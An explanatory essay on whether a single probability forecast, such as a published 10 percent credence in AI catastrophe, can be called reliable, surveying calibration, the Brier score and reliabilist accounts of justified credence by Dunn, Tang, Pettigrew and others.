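# Reliability of a single forecast: calibration and a 10 percent credence in AI catastrophe

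## Calibration and why a single forecast cannot have it

Calibration is the standard check on probability forecasts. Such a forecast expresses a credence, a degree of confidence in a proposition on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A weather forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain has a credence of 0.3 in rain. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days with that forecast, on 60 percent of the days with a 60 percent forecast, and so on for every number the forecaster uses. Checking this requires many forecasts and their outcomes.

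Since about 2020, several researchers have published credences of roughly 10 percent that AI will cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Such a catastrophe can happen at most once, so there will never be the series of similar outcomes that calibration requires, and it is unclear what it means to call one of these forecasts reliable. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several answers, all of which start from the ordinary case where there are many outcomes.

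### A hundred forecasts at 10 percent

Suppose a forecaster gives a credence of 10 percent to each of 100 independent propositions. If 10 percent is the right probability for each, the forecaster should expect 10 of them to come true. The standard deviation of that count is √(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of forecasts and p is the probability of each. Here it is √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. By chance, the count will fall between 4 and 16 about 97 percent of the time, and it will be exactly 10 only about 13 percent of the time.

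A forecaster may therefore be well calibrated if 7 or 13 of the propositions turn out true, but 30 would be strong evidence of poor calibration. Still, 100 forecasts are too few to reliably distinguish a probability of 10 percent from one of 15 percent. If the right probability were 15 percent throughout, the count would average 15 with a standard deviation of 3.6, so a result of 12 or 13 would be consistent with either probability.

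The assumption of independence matters a great deal. If the 100 forecasts all concern the same election, they come true or fail together. The number that come true is then either 0 or 100, with a standard deviation of 30, and the collection tests calibration no better than one forecast would. The same is true if a thousand researchers each give AI catastrophe a 10 percent chance, because their forecasts all share one outcome.

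In *Calibration*, the philosopher van Fraassen (1983) proved that an idealised forecaster is calibrated if they sort every day into exactly one kind, know how often it rains on days of that kind, and announce that frequency. Suppose 40 days are still and damp, with rain on 12 of them, and 60 are windy, with rain on 18. It rains on 30 percent of the days of each kind, so the forecaster announces 30 percent on all 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them. The same holds for any announced number, because if it rains with that frequency in each kind, it also rains with that frequency across those kinds combined. The proof depends on kinds with enough members to have a frequency such as 30 percent, since the frequency of rain in a kind with one member is either 0 or 1.

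Meteorologists have a second measure, the Brier score, which dates from 1950. It is the squared distance between the credence and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false:

Brier score = (credence − outcome)²

A lower score is better, and a forecaster's score is the average over all forecasts. If 10 of the 100 propositions above come true, the forecaster gets 0.81 on each of those 10 and 0.01 on each of the other 90, for an average of 0.09. Someone who had said 20 percent every time, or 0 every time, would average 0.10. The score rewards calibration and also, as van Fraassen notes, credences closer to 0 and 1.

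### The same credence with one outcome

The truth-ratio is the share of true propositions among those that received a given credence, and it varies more when there are fewer forecasts. For credences of 10 percent, its standard deviation is 0.3 divided by the square root of the number of forecasts. That is 3 percentage points with 100 forecasts, about 9.5 points with ten, and 30 points with one. Fewer forecasts also leave fewer possible values. A truth-ratio of exactly 10 percent is possible with ten forecasts but not with nine, and a single forecast can only have a truth-ratio of 0 or 1.

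Van Fraassen points out that if a set of propositions has only one member, a credence in it must be 0 or 1 to be perfectly calibrated. By this standard, a person who gives AI catastrophe a 10 percent chance fails whatever happens, and so does everyone else who is uncertain. A person who is certain and happens to be right passes, even if the certainty came from a horoscope. Van Fraassen takes this as a reason to loosen the standard, since we rarely know in advance how many questions we will face. That seems right, because the strict standard fails every uncertain forecast and so cannot separate the good ones from the bad.

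Unlike calibration, the Brier score applies to a single forecast. A credence of 10 percent scores 0.81 if the catastrophe happens and 0.01 if it does not, where lower is better. Neither score shows whether 10 percent was a good forecast. If no catastrophe comes, a person who said 1 percent scores 0.0001 and beats the person who said 10, and a person who said 0 beats them both. If the catastrophe does come, anyone who said 11 percent or more beats the person who said 10. With a single outcome, the score only ranks people by how much probability they gave to what happened, so a credence of 10 percent can never come first against a full range of rival forecasts.

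Defenders of the score can reply that its merits lie in expectation. Suppose the probability of catastrophe really is 0.1, and a forecaster announces some number q. The expected score is

0.1 × (1 − q)² + 0.9 × q²

and this is lowest, at 0.09, when q is 0.1. Announcing 10 percent is then the best policy. But the 0.1 and 0.9 in the formula are the very probabilities in dispute. Replace them with 0.01 and 0.99 and the best announcement becomes 1 percent. The formula gives forecasters a reason to report the credence they actually have, and no reason to think that credence correct.

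There is also a practical obstacle to scoring this forecast. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made expert forecasts testable by tying each one to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. The columnist Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is unsatisfactory when the forecast is the death of all humans. If that happened, nobody would be left to record the forecast's score of 0.81.

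### What the published figures refer to

Researchers and journalists often call a person's credence in AI catastrophe "p(doom)", but they disagree about what "doom" means. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) says the term typically refers to human extinction within the 21st century. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that some people also include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The word "catastrophe" is no clearer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and existential if it does not allow recovery. By that distinction, AI catastrophe as defined at the start is an existential risk.

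The best-known early figures also concern existential catastrophe. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gave a figure for "unaligned" AI, roughly AI whose goals conflict with human values. Ord explains in *The Precipice Revisited* that existential risk includes extinction and other ways humanity could permanently lose its entire potential. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered a narrower scenario, in which AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. He reached his figure by assigning credences to six premises.

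More recent estimates often concern deaths. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, posted an estimate, quoted by Harford, of the chance that AI kills all humans. In the same month the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which four AI models estimate the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population, with AI as the proximate cause. The institute asks a panel of human experts similar questions, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their answers under different assumptions about the speed of AI progress.

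| Estimate | Date | Event | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's *The Precipice* | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | About 10% within 100 years |
| Carlsmith | April 2021 | Permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity by power-seeking AI | About 5% by 2070 |
| Carlsmith, revised | May 2022 | The same | Over 10% by 2070 |
| Hubinger, in Harford | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Over 10% within ten years |
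| Forecasting Research Institute, median of AI models | September 2026 | AI causes the death of at least 10% of people | 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median human expert | May–June 2026 | A similar event | 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median human expert, if AI progress by 2030 is rapid | May–June 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years because of AI | 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |

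The 10 percent figures in this table mean different things. Ord's covers a century and Hubinger's a decade. A constant yearly risk that gives 10 percent over ten years would give about 65 percent over a hundred, although Hubinger may not think the risk is constant. The experts' 10 percent is conditional on the pace of AI progress, and the same panel's median falls to 2 percent by 2100 if progress is slow. An event that kills a tenth of humanity might not be an AI catastrophe in the sense used here, because the survivors might recover and keep control. People could also lose control permanently without mass deaths.

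Reports of one person's view can differ too. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a "catastrophic outcome" at 10 to 25 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute describes Amodei's estimate as a 25 percent chance of human extinction.

Some of the forecasters put little weight on the exact number. Carlsmith called his first estimate "highly-unstable", and thirteen months later he had at least doubled it. Ord wrote that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so his figure for AI could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percent. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who gave a range of 10 to 20 percent in August 2026, told CNN that anyone who offers such probabilities is reporting a gut feeling. Other published figures are far from 10 percent, such as the 99.99 percent that Scribner lists for the AI safety researcher Roman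 Yampolskiy.

### Four questions about one credence

People who dispute a figure like this may be asking whether the credence is coherent, whether the evidence supports it, whether it is accurate, or whether the forecaster formed it in a reliable way. A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the others.

Coherent credences obey the rules of probability. One rule is that a proposition is at least as probable as any proposition that implies it. If AI kills all humans within ten years, then an AI catastrophe happens before 2100, so anyone who shares Hubinger's credence of more than 10 percent in the former must also give the latter more than 10 percent. The AI models' medians are consistent with this rule, at 8.5 percent for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 and 6 percent for one that AI causes.

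Credences can be perfectly calibrated and still incoherent. Van Fraassen imagines someone who, on each of 100 days, assigns a credence of 3/10 to rain, 1/2 to rain or snow, and 3/10 to rain, snow or hail. It never rains, but it snows on 50 days, and it snows or hails on 60. Of the 200 propositions assigned 3/10, 60 are true, and of the 100 assigned 1/2, 50 are true, so the person is perfectly calibrated. But they have given "rain, snow or hail" a lower credence than "rain or snow", which implies it. Van Fraassen therefore checks calibration separately for each type of event.

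Van Fraassen then uses calibration to argue for coherence, and the argument covers single forecasts. He asks whether a set of credences could be brought as close to calibration as we like by adding further cases that receive the same credences, not whether it is already calibrated. Credences of 10 percent in catastrophe and 90 percent in its absence pass this test, because we can imagine nine more cases and let the catastrophe happen in one of the ten. Two credences that added up to 110 percent would fail, because the shares of cases with and without a catastrophe always add up to 100 percent. He proves the general result that credences pass exactly when they obey the probability rules. The argument is elegant, but it establishes little about a single forecast, since credences of 60 percent in catastrophe and 40 percent in its absence also pass.

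Whether the evidence supports 10 percent is much harder to judge, and it is probably the question most critics of these estimates have in mind. Van Fraassen calls a credence reasonable or unreasonable by what the person knew at the time, and compares it to a decision to spend the evening at the theatre. The reviews, the ticket price and the alternatives determine whether that decision was reasonable, regardless of whether the play turns out to be good enough to vindicate it.

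Philosophers disagree about how far evidence determines the probability a person should hold. Henry Kyburg tried to give rules for deriving the one correct probability from a person's statistical information. Van Fraassen thinks rationality only sets limits, within which people can choose. On van Fraassen's view, but not Kyburg's, two people with the same evidence about AI can both be right to hold different credences in catastrophe, such as 5 and 10 percent.

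Accuracy is closeness to the truth, and the Brier score measures it well enough for a single credence. A 10 percent credence in AI catastrophe will turn out fairly accurate if no catastrophe happens and very inaccurate if one does. Nobody can know in advance which it will be, and someone with no evidence may score better than the person who held the 10 percent credence.

The remaining question is whether the forecaster's method tends to produce good credences. Two people may reach a 10 percent credence in rain tomorrow by different methods, one by consulting a weather model with a long record and the other by drawing a number from a hat. Their credences are equally accurate, and if both people can see the same sky, the evidence supports both credences equally well.

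One correct forecast is weak evidence of how the forecaster made it. Harford retells a story in which King Louis XI's astrologer predicted that a lady of the court would die within a week. She did, and the king concluded that the astrologer either could see the future or had murdered her.

We ordinarily judge whether a forecasting method is reliable by looking at its other results, and calibration is one way to do that. For a forecast of AI catastrophe, it is hard to decide which other results count. Van Fraassen describes someone who gives rain a credence of 1/6 and then gives 1/6 to an ace on each of a thousand throws of a fair die. Calibration over all 1,001 forecasts will probably be very good, but this is no evidence for or against the forecast of rain. The added forecasts have to resemble the original in some way that is relevant to how the forecaster reached it.

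One can find such cases by varying either the question or the world. Varying the question means looking at what the same person or method said about other questions in the actual world, some of which have already been settled. Varying the world means still asking whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but considering the share of possible situations in which the answer is yes. These can be the situations that could easily have come about, or every situation that the forecaster's evidence leaves open.

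## Reliability as a property of the process behind a credence

The idea that an opinion's standing depends on the method behind it comes from work on plain belief, which a person either has or lacks. In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A process is reliable if most of the beliefs it produces are true, as with careful looking but not wishful thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* explains that Goldman used only notions such as truth and causation because he wanted to define justification without circularity.

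Judging a process by the share of its beliefs that are true does not work directly for credences, because a credence of 10 percent is neither true nor false. Counting how many of the propositions are true can also mislead, as an example in Tang's *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* shows. In a city where it rains on 90 percent of days, someone gives rain a credence of 51 percent every day for a month, and it happens to rain every day. All the propositions are true, but the credences are much too low. The count is even less useful for low credences, since most propositions that warrant a credence of 10 percent are false.

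### Ramsey's habits and Dunn's procedure

Frank Ramsey had already suggested a better comparison in an essay published in 1931. He treated a way of forming opinions as a habit, and judged the habit by comparing the confidence it produces with how often the resulting opinions are true. A habit of giving 10 percent to a certain kind of proposition is a good one if about a tenth of those propositions are true. Ramsey praised or blamed an opinion according to the habit that produced it. He meant this to cover opinions from memory and direct observation as well as from inference, as Tang points out in a separate article on Ramsey.

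Dunn develops Ramsey's suggestion most fully in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*. Dunn's procedure for measuring the reliability of a process has four steps.

1. Collect all the propositions to which the process assigns a credence, both in fact and in nearby situations (ways things could easily have gone).
2. Group the propositions by the credence they received.
3. For each group, take the squared difference between the credence and the truth-ratio.
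4. Average these squared differences, giving larger groups more weight.

In symbols, if group j contains n of the N propositions, all with credence b, and a share r of them are true, then

Calibration score = Σⱼ (nⱼ/N) × (rⱼ − bⱼ)²

and a score of 0 is perfect. Suppose a process gives 10 percent to 80 propositions, of which 12 are true, and 50 percent to 20 propositions, of which 10 are true. The truth-ratio of the first group is 15 percent, so the score is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0² = 0.002.

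Dunn includes nearby situations, those that could easily have arisen, because a process can match the truth-ratios by luck. They also matter for rare forecasts, because a process that has produced only one credence so far may produce many more across these situations, in which case its truth-ratio need not be 0 or 1.

### Why not use the average Brier score?

Dunn uses three ways of identifying birds to argue against the seemingly simpler view that a process is reliable if its credences have a low average Brier score. Process a gives a credence of 95 percent that there is a blue jay in a tree whenever it registers a blue patch, and there is one 95 percent of the time. Process b gives a credence of 70 percent that there is a cardinal whenever it registers a red patch, and there is one only 70 percent of the time because berries are red too. Process a* works like a but gives a credence of only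 60 percent, although there is still a blue jay in 95 percent of cases.

Process a* has a better average Brier score than process b, even though a* is badly matched to its surroundings and b is perfectly matched. The scores are 0.0475 for a, 0.17 for a* and 0.21 for b, where lower is better. If we judged credences by the average Brier score of the process that produced them, the underconfident credence in a blue jay would be better justified than the accurate credence in a cardinal.

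The same bias affects any process that gives middling credences. A process that always gives a credence of 90 percent, when 90 percent of the propositions are true, gets an average score of 0.09, while one that always gives 60 percent, when 60 percent are true, gets a worse average of 0.24. Dunn thinks it should be possible for the second process to be as reliable as the first. A witness who is 60 percent confident that an assailant had brown hair may have exactly the confidence that their view of the assailant warrants.

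A reliabilist could reply that b is in a bad position. When red patches are a poor guide to cardinals, a plain belief that there is a cardinal is poorly justified, so perhaps a credence is too. Dunn answers that a plain belief can only be true more or less often, whereas a credence can also be adjusted to match how often the belief is true. Given what b responds to, 70 percent is the best possible credence, while process a* could do better with a credence of 95 percent.

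This answer is convincing, but the Brier score is still useful. It correctly ranks a* and a, which face the same question with the same information. It goes wrong only when we compare processes that face questions of different difficulty.

The reason is that the Brier score is the sum of two quantities, as meteorologists showed in the 1960s and 1970s. Take a group of propositions with credence b and truth-ratio r. Its average Brier score is

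r(1 − b)² + (1 − r)b² = (r − b)² + r(1 − r)

The first term on the right is the calibration score. The second term depends only on the mix of true and false propositions in the group. It is 0 if all are true or all are false, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if half are true. Averaged over all the groups, it measures discrimination, the ability to separate true propositions from false ones. Dunn calls it the refinement score.

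Two ways of diagnosing a broken finger show the difference. Of 100 patients with a swollen finger, 70 have a broken one. Process c uses only the swelling and assigns each patient a 70 percent probability of a break. Process d also uses pain. It assigns 50 percent to the 50 patients with little pain, 25 of whom have a broken finger, and 90 percent to the 50 with a lot of pain, 45 of whom do.

| Process | Credence | Truth-ratio | Calibration | Discrimination | Average Brier score |
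|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (blue jay) | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| b (cardinal) | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| a* (timid blue jay) | 60% | 95% | 0.1225 | 0.0475 | 0.17 |
| c (swelling) | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| d (swelling and pain) | 50% or 90% | 50% or 90% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Lower is better in the last three columns. Processes a* and d have the same Brier score because d is perfectly calibrated on a hard question and a* is poorly calibrated on an easy one.

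Any doctor would prefer d to c, but both are perfectly reliable by Dunn's measure, provided the proportions are not accidental. Dunn accepts this and says that d is better at discrimination. Likewise, if one doctor's plain beliefs that a finger is "broken or jammed" are true 90 percent of the time, and so are another doctor's plain beliefs that a finger is broken, the two doctors are equally reliable, although the second is more informative. If one doctor can use both c and d, Dunn finds it plausible that a credence from d is better justified, since d uses all the evidence that c uses and more.

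A perfectly calibrated process can assign a 10 percent credence to a group of cases even if a sharper process would assign 2 percent to some of them and 50 percent to others.

### Cheap calibration

If calibration is so separate from discrimination, it may be too easy to achieve. Goldman raised this worry in 1986, after considering a standard much like Dunn's. Suppose 70 percent of the propositions someone has an opinion about are true. That person could become perfectly calibrated by giving each one a credence of 70 percent, whether it concerns arithmetic or tomorrow's lottery. The philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld had noted the same problem a year earlier.

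Dunn replies that the figure of 70 percent is probably an accident. If things had gone slightly differently, the person would have had opinions about other propositions, with a different truth-ratio. Once we count these nearby situations, the uniform credence no longer matches the truth-ratio.

The reply handles forecasters who are calibrated by fluke, but not those who are calibrated because they repeat a stable frequency. Tang describes a forecaster who knows that it rains on 20 percent of days in a city and announces 20 percent every morning without looking at the weather data. If the climate is steady, this forecaster is calibrated in nearby situations too. But a 20 percent credence in rain on Wednesday is unjustified if the forecaster has ignored strong evidence of an approaching storm.

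An even easier method, which requires no knowledge of frequencies, is to give 50 percent to every proposition and 50 percent to its negation. Exactly one of each pair is true, so the truth-ratio is 50 percent in every possible situation. Someone who treats all questions this way, and so gives 50 percent to an AI catastrophe and 50 percent to its absence, has used a perfectly reliable process by Dunn's measure.

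Dunn also accepts this result. A person who sees a tiger running towards them, and believes only that either there is a tiger or there is not, is forming beliefs in a way that is perfectly reliable but useless. Similarly, giving 50 percent to everything is reliable but has the worst possible discrimination score.

Wanting to be calibrated also doesn't require anyone to adopt the method. People who give some propositions 80 percent and their negations 20 percent can be sure that switching to 50 percent for all of them would not make their calibration worse. But if they think 80 percent of the original propositions are true, they already expect to be perfectly calibrated and have no reason to switch.

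These replies are consistent, but they allow a process to be reliable without being informative. Few people who ask whether a 10 percent credence in AI catastrophe is reliable would be satisfied to learn that it came from a process as uninformative as assigning 50 percent to everything.

### Tang's grounds

Tang thinks that calibration fails as an account of justified credence because it ignores the evidence a person has. His alternative starts from the ground of a credence, the evidence on which the person actually bases it. This adapts a theory of plain belief by William Alston, on which a belief is justified if its ground makes it very likely to be true. A credence of x in a proposition is justified, according to Tang, if it meets two conditions:

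- the objective probability of the proposition, given the ground, is about x;
- the person has no fuller ground that would make this probability noticeably different from x.

The second condition covers cases of ignored evidence. Suppose you seem to see an elephant and become confident that it is there, but you also remember taking a drug that causes hallucinations of elephants. Your high credence is unjustified because an elephant is likely given your visual experience alone, but not given your memory as well. The credence of the forecaster who ignores the weather data is unjustified for the same reason.

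Middling credences can be perfectly reliable on this account. If you see a silhouette that could be a horse, and half of such silhouettes are horses, then 50 percent is exactly the right credence that this one is a horse.

Tang uses "objective probability" to mean a hypothetical frequency, the share of cases in which the proposition would be true if the relevant situation were repeated many times. He avoids objective chance partly because, on some views, all chances in a deterministic world are 0 or 1. He also avoids defining the probability by how strongly the evidence supports the proposition, because that could turn out to mean the credence a person would be justified in having, which the theory is supposed to explain.

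Comesaña argues in *Whither Evidentialist Reliabilism?* that evidential probability is the only kind of probability that can define reliability. If that is right, asking whether a forecast is reliable is the same as asking whether the evidence supports it.

Tang's account also allows for degrees of justification, since a credence is better justified the closer it is to the objective probability. Tang leaves open how to measure closeness, and Zhao (2022), in *Reliability, Accessibility, and Justified Credence*, objects that the account does not properly explain degrees of justification. The lack of a measure matters for forecasts of AI catastrophe, where nobody would demand an exact match. If the objective probability given the ground is 10 percent, a credence of 5 percent is only 5 points off but is half the right figure, so whether it counts as close depends on whether we measure by difference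 or by ratio.

### Pettigrew's argument that the two accounts agree

Dunn starts from processes and Tang from evidence, but Pettigrew (2018), in *What is justified credence?*, argues that their accounts agree on which credences are justified. The argument first requires a change to Tang's second condition, and two examples motivate that change.

In one example, you draw a ball from an urn of 100 numbered balls, half of them white and half black. You see that the ball is white and numbered 73, but you ignore the colour and, based on the number alone, give 50 percent credence to ball 73 being white. The number does make this 50 percent likely, but your whole visual experience makes it almost certain. Tang's second condition therefore counts the credence as unjustified, which seems right.

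In the other example, a friend rolls a fair die, looks at it, and tells you that the number is below 4 and that it is above 1. The friend tells me only that it is 2 or 3. We both give 50 percent to an even number, simply because the die is fair. Our total information is the same, and makes an even number 50 percent likely. But one of your grounds, that the number is below 4, makes an even number only one third likely. Your credence therefore fails Tang's second condition and mine meets it, but Pettigrew sees no reason to treat us differently.

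Pettigrew concludes that a credence can be justified in two ways. It is doxastically justified if it matches the objective probability given the ground the person actually used, and propositionally justified if it matches the objective probability given the fullest ground the person has. The 50 percent credence in a white ball is only doxastically justified. The same could be true of a 10 percent credence in AI catastrophe if a researcher takes it from a survey of experts and ignores everything else they know about AI.

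The argument for agreement then takes four steps.

1. A credence could count as the product of many different processes. Pettigrew picks out one by its ground: the process of giving credence x to proposition X on ground g.
2. This process only ever produces the credence x, so by Dunn's standard it is calibrated if its truth-ratio is x.
3. Its outputs, here and in nearby situations, are the cases in which the person has ground g. Its truth-ratio is therefore the share of those cases in which X is true.
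4. That share is roughly the objective probability of X given g, if objective probability is a hypothetical frequency.

So the process is calibrated just when the credence is close to the objective probability given its ground, which is Tang's first condition.

The last step is the loosest, because a hypothetical frequency might include cases far from the actual world, while Dunn counts only nearby ones. Pettigrew claims only that the two are something like the same. The first step also makes Dunn's processes much narrower. Process d gave two different credences to propositions about a hundred patients, but each of Pettigrew's processes gives one credence to one proposition.

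### Why a match is worth having

Pettigrew thinks that Dunn and Tang identify the right credences without explaining why anyone should want them. A credence could also match, for example, the share of people with the same evidence who have any opinion on the question, but nobody would think that made it a better credence. Pettigrew calls this the connection problem, because an account of justification should connect justification to something of value.

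Pettigrew thinks calibration cannot be what makes credences valuable. If a proposition is true, credences of 99 percent in it and 1 percent in its negation are excellent, but they are not perfectly calibrated. Credences of 50 percent in both would be perfectly calibrated, though much less useful.

Pettigrew answers that we want credences to be accurate, so we should look for the one with the best expected accuracy given our ground. If the objective probability of the proposition given the ground is p, the credence with the best expected Brier score is p, just as 10 percent was the best announcement when the probability of catastrophe was 0.1. The same holds for every strictly proper measure of accuracy, meaning one on which, whatever the probability, the credence equal to it has higher expected accuracy than any other. On this view, matching the objective probability is valuable because it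 is the best available means to accuracy.

The same reasoning explains when a plain belief is justified. If a true belief has value R, a false one has value −W, and having no opinion has value 0, then believing is better than having no opinion when the probability that the belief is true is above W/(R + W). If a false belief is three times as bad as a true one is good, the threshold is 75 percent.

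This is a good answer to the connection problem, and it is consistent with Dunn's case against the Brier score. Dunn's bird example shows that we should not compare the scores of processes applied to different questions. Pettigrew compares different credences in the same proposition, based on the same ground, and there the score favours the calibrated credence.

The answer depends on there being an objective probability, and it doesn't help us find it. The statistician Clifton, in *Reliable credence and the foundations of statistics*, objects to Tang's and Pettigrew's accounts for this reason. Clifton proposes instead that we prefer the available process with the best average Brier score so far in cases with the same ground.

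Clifton describes two friends who guess the names of flowers and check a guidebook after each guess. To decide whom to believe about a flower in dim light, one can compare their records on all the flowers or only on those they saw in dim light. The second comparison is more relevant but uses fewer cases, so it is more subject to chance. This choice is especially awkward for AI catastrophe because there are no past cases with the same ground and a known answer, so any record must come from cases that differ in important ways.

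### Joining reliability to the Bayesian rules

None of these accounts requires a person's credences to fit together. In the urn example, you could give 50 percent to a white ball because of its number, and almost 0 to a black ball because of what you see. Both credences match the grounds you used, so both are doxastically justified. The ball must be white or black, but your credences add up to about 50 percent instead of 100.

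Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, objects that Dunn, Tang and Pettigrew all allow fully justified credences to break the Bayesian rules of coherence and conditionalisation. Under conditionalisation, a person who learns evidence e should have a new credence in p equal to their old credence in p and e together, divided by their old credence in e.

Beddor aims to derive both rules from reliability. He begins with a person's priors, the credences they have before any evidence, and scores each one by its average accuracy across a set of relevantly similar worlds. Accuracy here is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. If there are two such worlds, one rainy and one sunny, a 90 percent credence in rain scores 0.99 in the first and 0.19 in the second, for an average of 0.59. A 20 percent credence averages 0.66, and a 50 percent credence averages 0.75, the highest possible.

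In general, the most reliable credence in a proposition equals the share of the worlds in which the proposition is true. Since these shares obey the laws of probability, the most reliable set of credences is always coherent.

For later credences, Beddor scores the process that turns evidence into credences. Suppose it rains in half of the similar worlds, and when you look outside, appearances are right 90 percent of the time. If you always stay at 50 percent, your average score is 0.75. If you move to 90 percent when it looks rainy and 10 percent when it does not, your average is 0.91, and no process that relies only on how things look does better. Conditionalisation gives these same credences. Beddor shows that this holds generally if a person starts with the most reliable priors, learns only truths, and knows what they have learned.

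The condition on priors matters because someone can follow the Bayesian rules perfectly and still be very unreliable. Beddor imagines such a person, who becomes less confident that the next emerald will be green with each green emerald they see. Likewise, two researchers who respond flawlessly to the same news about AI may differ in reliability because one started with better priors.

Scoring by accuracy makes the 50 percent method unattractive, since it never averages more than 0.75, but such scoring separates low credences only slightly. If AI catastrophe happens in 10 percent of the similar worlds, a prior of 10 percent averages 0.91, a prior of 5 percent averages 0.9075, and complete certainty that there will be no catastrophe averages 0.90. A fixed pass mark of 0.9 would hardly distinguish them. Beddor suggests that the pass mark should be the highest score the person can achieve.

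Tang's objection to a similar proposal arises here too. People who reason badly, and cannot do any better, would have perfectly justified credences. Clifton replies that it hardly matters whether we call a credence perfectly justified if it is the only one available, and that a poor score may prompt people to look for a better method. That is reasonable advice, but it means accepting that a credence can pass the test and still be poor.

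### Varying the world or the proposition

Pettigrew's proof obscures a disagreement that matters for events that can happen only once. The proof holds the proposition fixed, so to judge a 10 percent credence in AI catastrophe, we look at the situations in which the forecaster has the same ground for that credence and find the share in which AI causes a catastrophe.

Tang lets the proposition vary because he thinks an unrepeatable event would otherwise have a frequency of 0 or 1. He considers other propositions to which the same mental mechanism would give a credence of 10 percent, and asks what share are true.

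The two tests can give different results. Suppose a forecaster reads expert arguments about new technologies and gives 10 percent to many predicted disasters, a tenth of which happen. Suppose also that AI catastrophe happens in 40 percent of the situations in which the forecaster would have this evidence about AI. The 10 percent credence in AI catastrophe is then justified by Tang's test, provided no fuller ground counts against it, but is much too low by Pettigrew's. Dunn's procedure varies both the world and the proposition, so its result would depend on how many of the collected propositions are about AI catastrophe.

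## Judging a forecast by the same method's answers to other questions

Tang's test is designed to cover events that we cannot sensibly imagine recurring. If someone tosses a coin only once, we can still imagine many tosses of similar coins and expect half to land heads. Charles Darwin's birth in 1809 is harder to treat this way because it makes little sense to imagine it happening many times, yet a person can reasonably be less than certain of the date.

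Tang imagines a pupil, Ida, who has a credence of 90 percent that Darwin was born in 1809 because her biology teacher said so. To judge this credence, Tang looks at other claims about Darwin to which Ida gives 90 percent because the same teacher made them. If about 90 percent of those claims are true, her credence in the date may well be justified.

By the same test, a 10 percent credence in AI catastrophe is reliable if about 10 percent of the propositions to which the same process gives that credence are true. The other propositions might concern epidemics, wars or new products. Many of them already have known answers, so we can apply the test without waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens. But the result depends heavily on which credences count as coming from the same process.

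### Padding the record

In van Fraassen's example, a forecaster gives a credence of 1/6 to rain and to an ace on each of a thousand die rolls. If every proposition with the same credence counts, the proportion that turn out true will probably fall between 14 and 19 percent, because there will be about 167 aces, with a standard deviation of 12. Whether it rains changes that proportion by only a tenth of a percentage point.

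In van Fraassen's next version of the example, the forecaster gives 1/6 to rain and also 1/6 to no rain. These credences add up to 1/3 instead of 1, but the forecaster is still well calibrated over all 1,002 propositions.

Anyone could build a calibrated record around a 10 percent credence in AI catastrophe by also giving a 10 percent chance that a ten-sided die will land on one, for each of many rolls. A more realistic case is a forecaster who has given 10 percent to hundreds of outcomes in elections and sports, and now gives it to AI catastrophe. A well-calibrated record on those questions is evidence of some skill, but it bears on the AI forecast only if the forecaster thinks about AI in much the same way as about elections and sports.

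Van Fraassen's remedy is to add only cases that the forecaster treats alike, meaning that the forecaster gives them the same credences on every question asked about them. He would prefer to require that the forecaster put them in the same reference class, the set of cases whose frequency is used to judge a particular case. But people often cannot say which class they used. He gives the example of experts who can tell a chick's sex but cannot explain how. The remedy works for days with similar weather, but a forecaster would treat no other real case like AI catastrophe, so we would have to imagine such cases.

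### One forecast, many processes

Any one forecast comes from a process that belongs to many types, and these types differ in reliability. Philosophers call this the generality problem. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998), the standard statement of it, describes a man who looks out of his window and judges that there is a maple tree nearby. It is correct to say that he is using his eyesight, which is fairly reliable. It is also correct to say that he is recognising a maple by its leaves, which is much more reliable, or that he is identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction (here, a pane of glass), which is generally unreliable.

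The same thing happens with AI. Suppose an expert works through a chain of arguments and arrives at a 10 percent credence in AI catastrophe. The figures below are invented, and each row counts only propositions that received 10 percent and whose answers we now know.

| Process type (invented figures) | Propositions given 10% | True | Truth-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts by experts | 2,000 | 210 | 10.5% |
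| Forecasts of unprecedented harm | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Predictions of doom | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| Multi-step arguments about technology | 60 | 15 | 25% |

The 10 percent credence is almost exactly right if judged as an expert forecast, more than twice as high as it should be if judged as a forecast of unprecedented harm, and much too low if judged as a multi-step argument about technology.

Chance could explain some of the differences. With a perfectly calibrated process, two or fewer of 50 claims given a 10 percent probability would turn out true about 11 percent of the time. Fifteen or more of 60 would turn out true less than 0.1 percent of the time, so at least the last row's underlying rate does differ from 10 percent.

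Track records are especially flawed for predictions of human extinction. Nobody would be left to count a correct one, so any record of them will show that none came true, however large the risks were.

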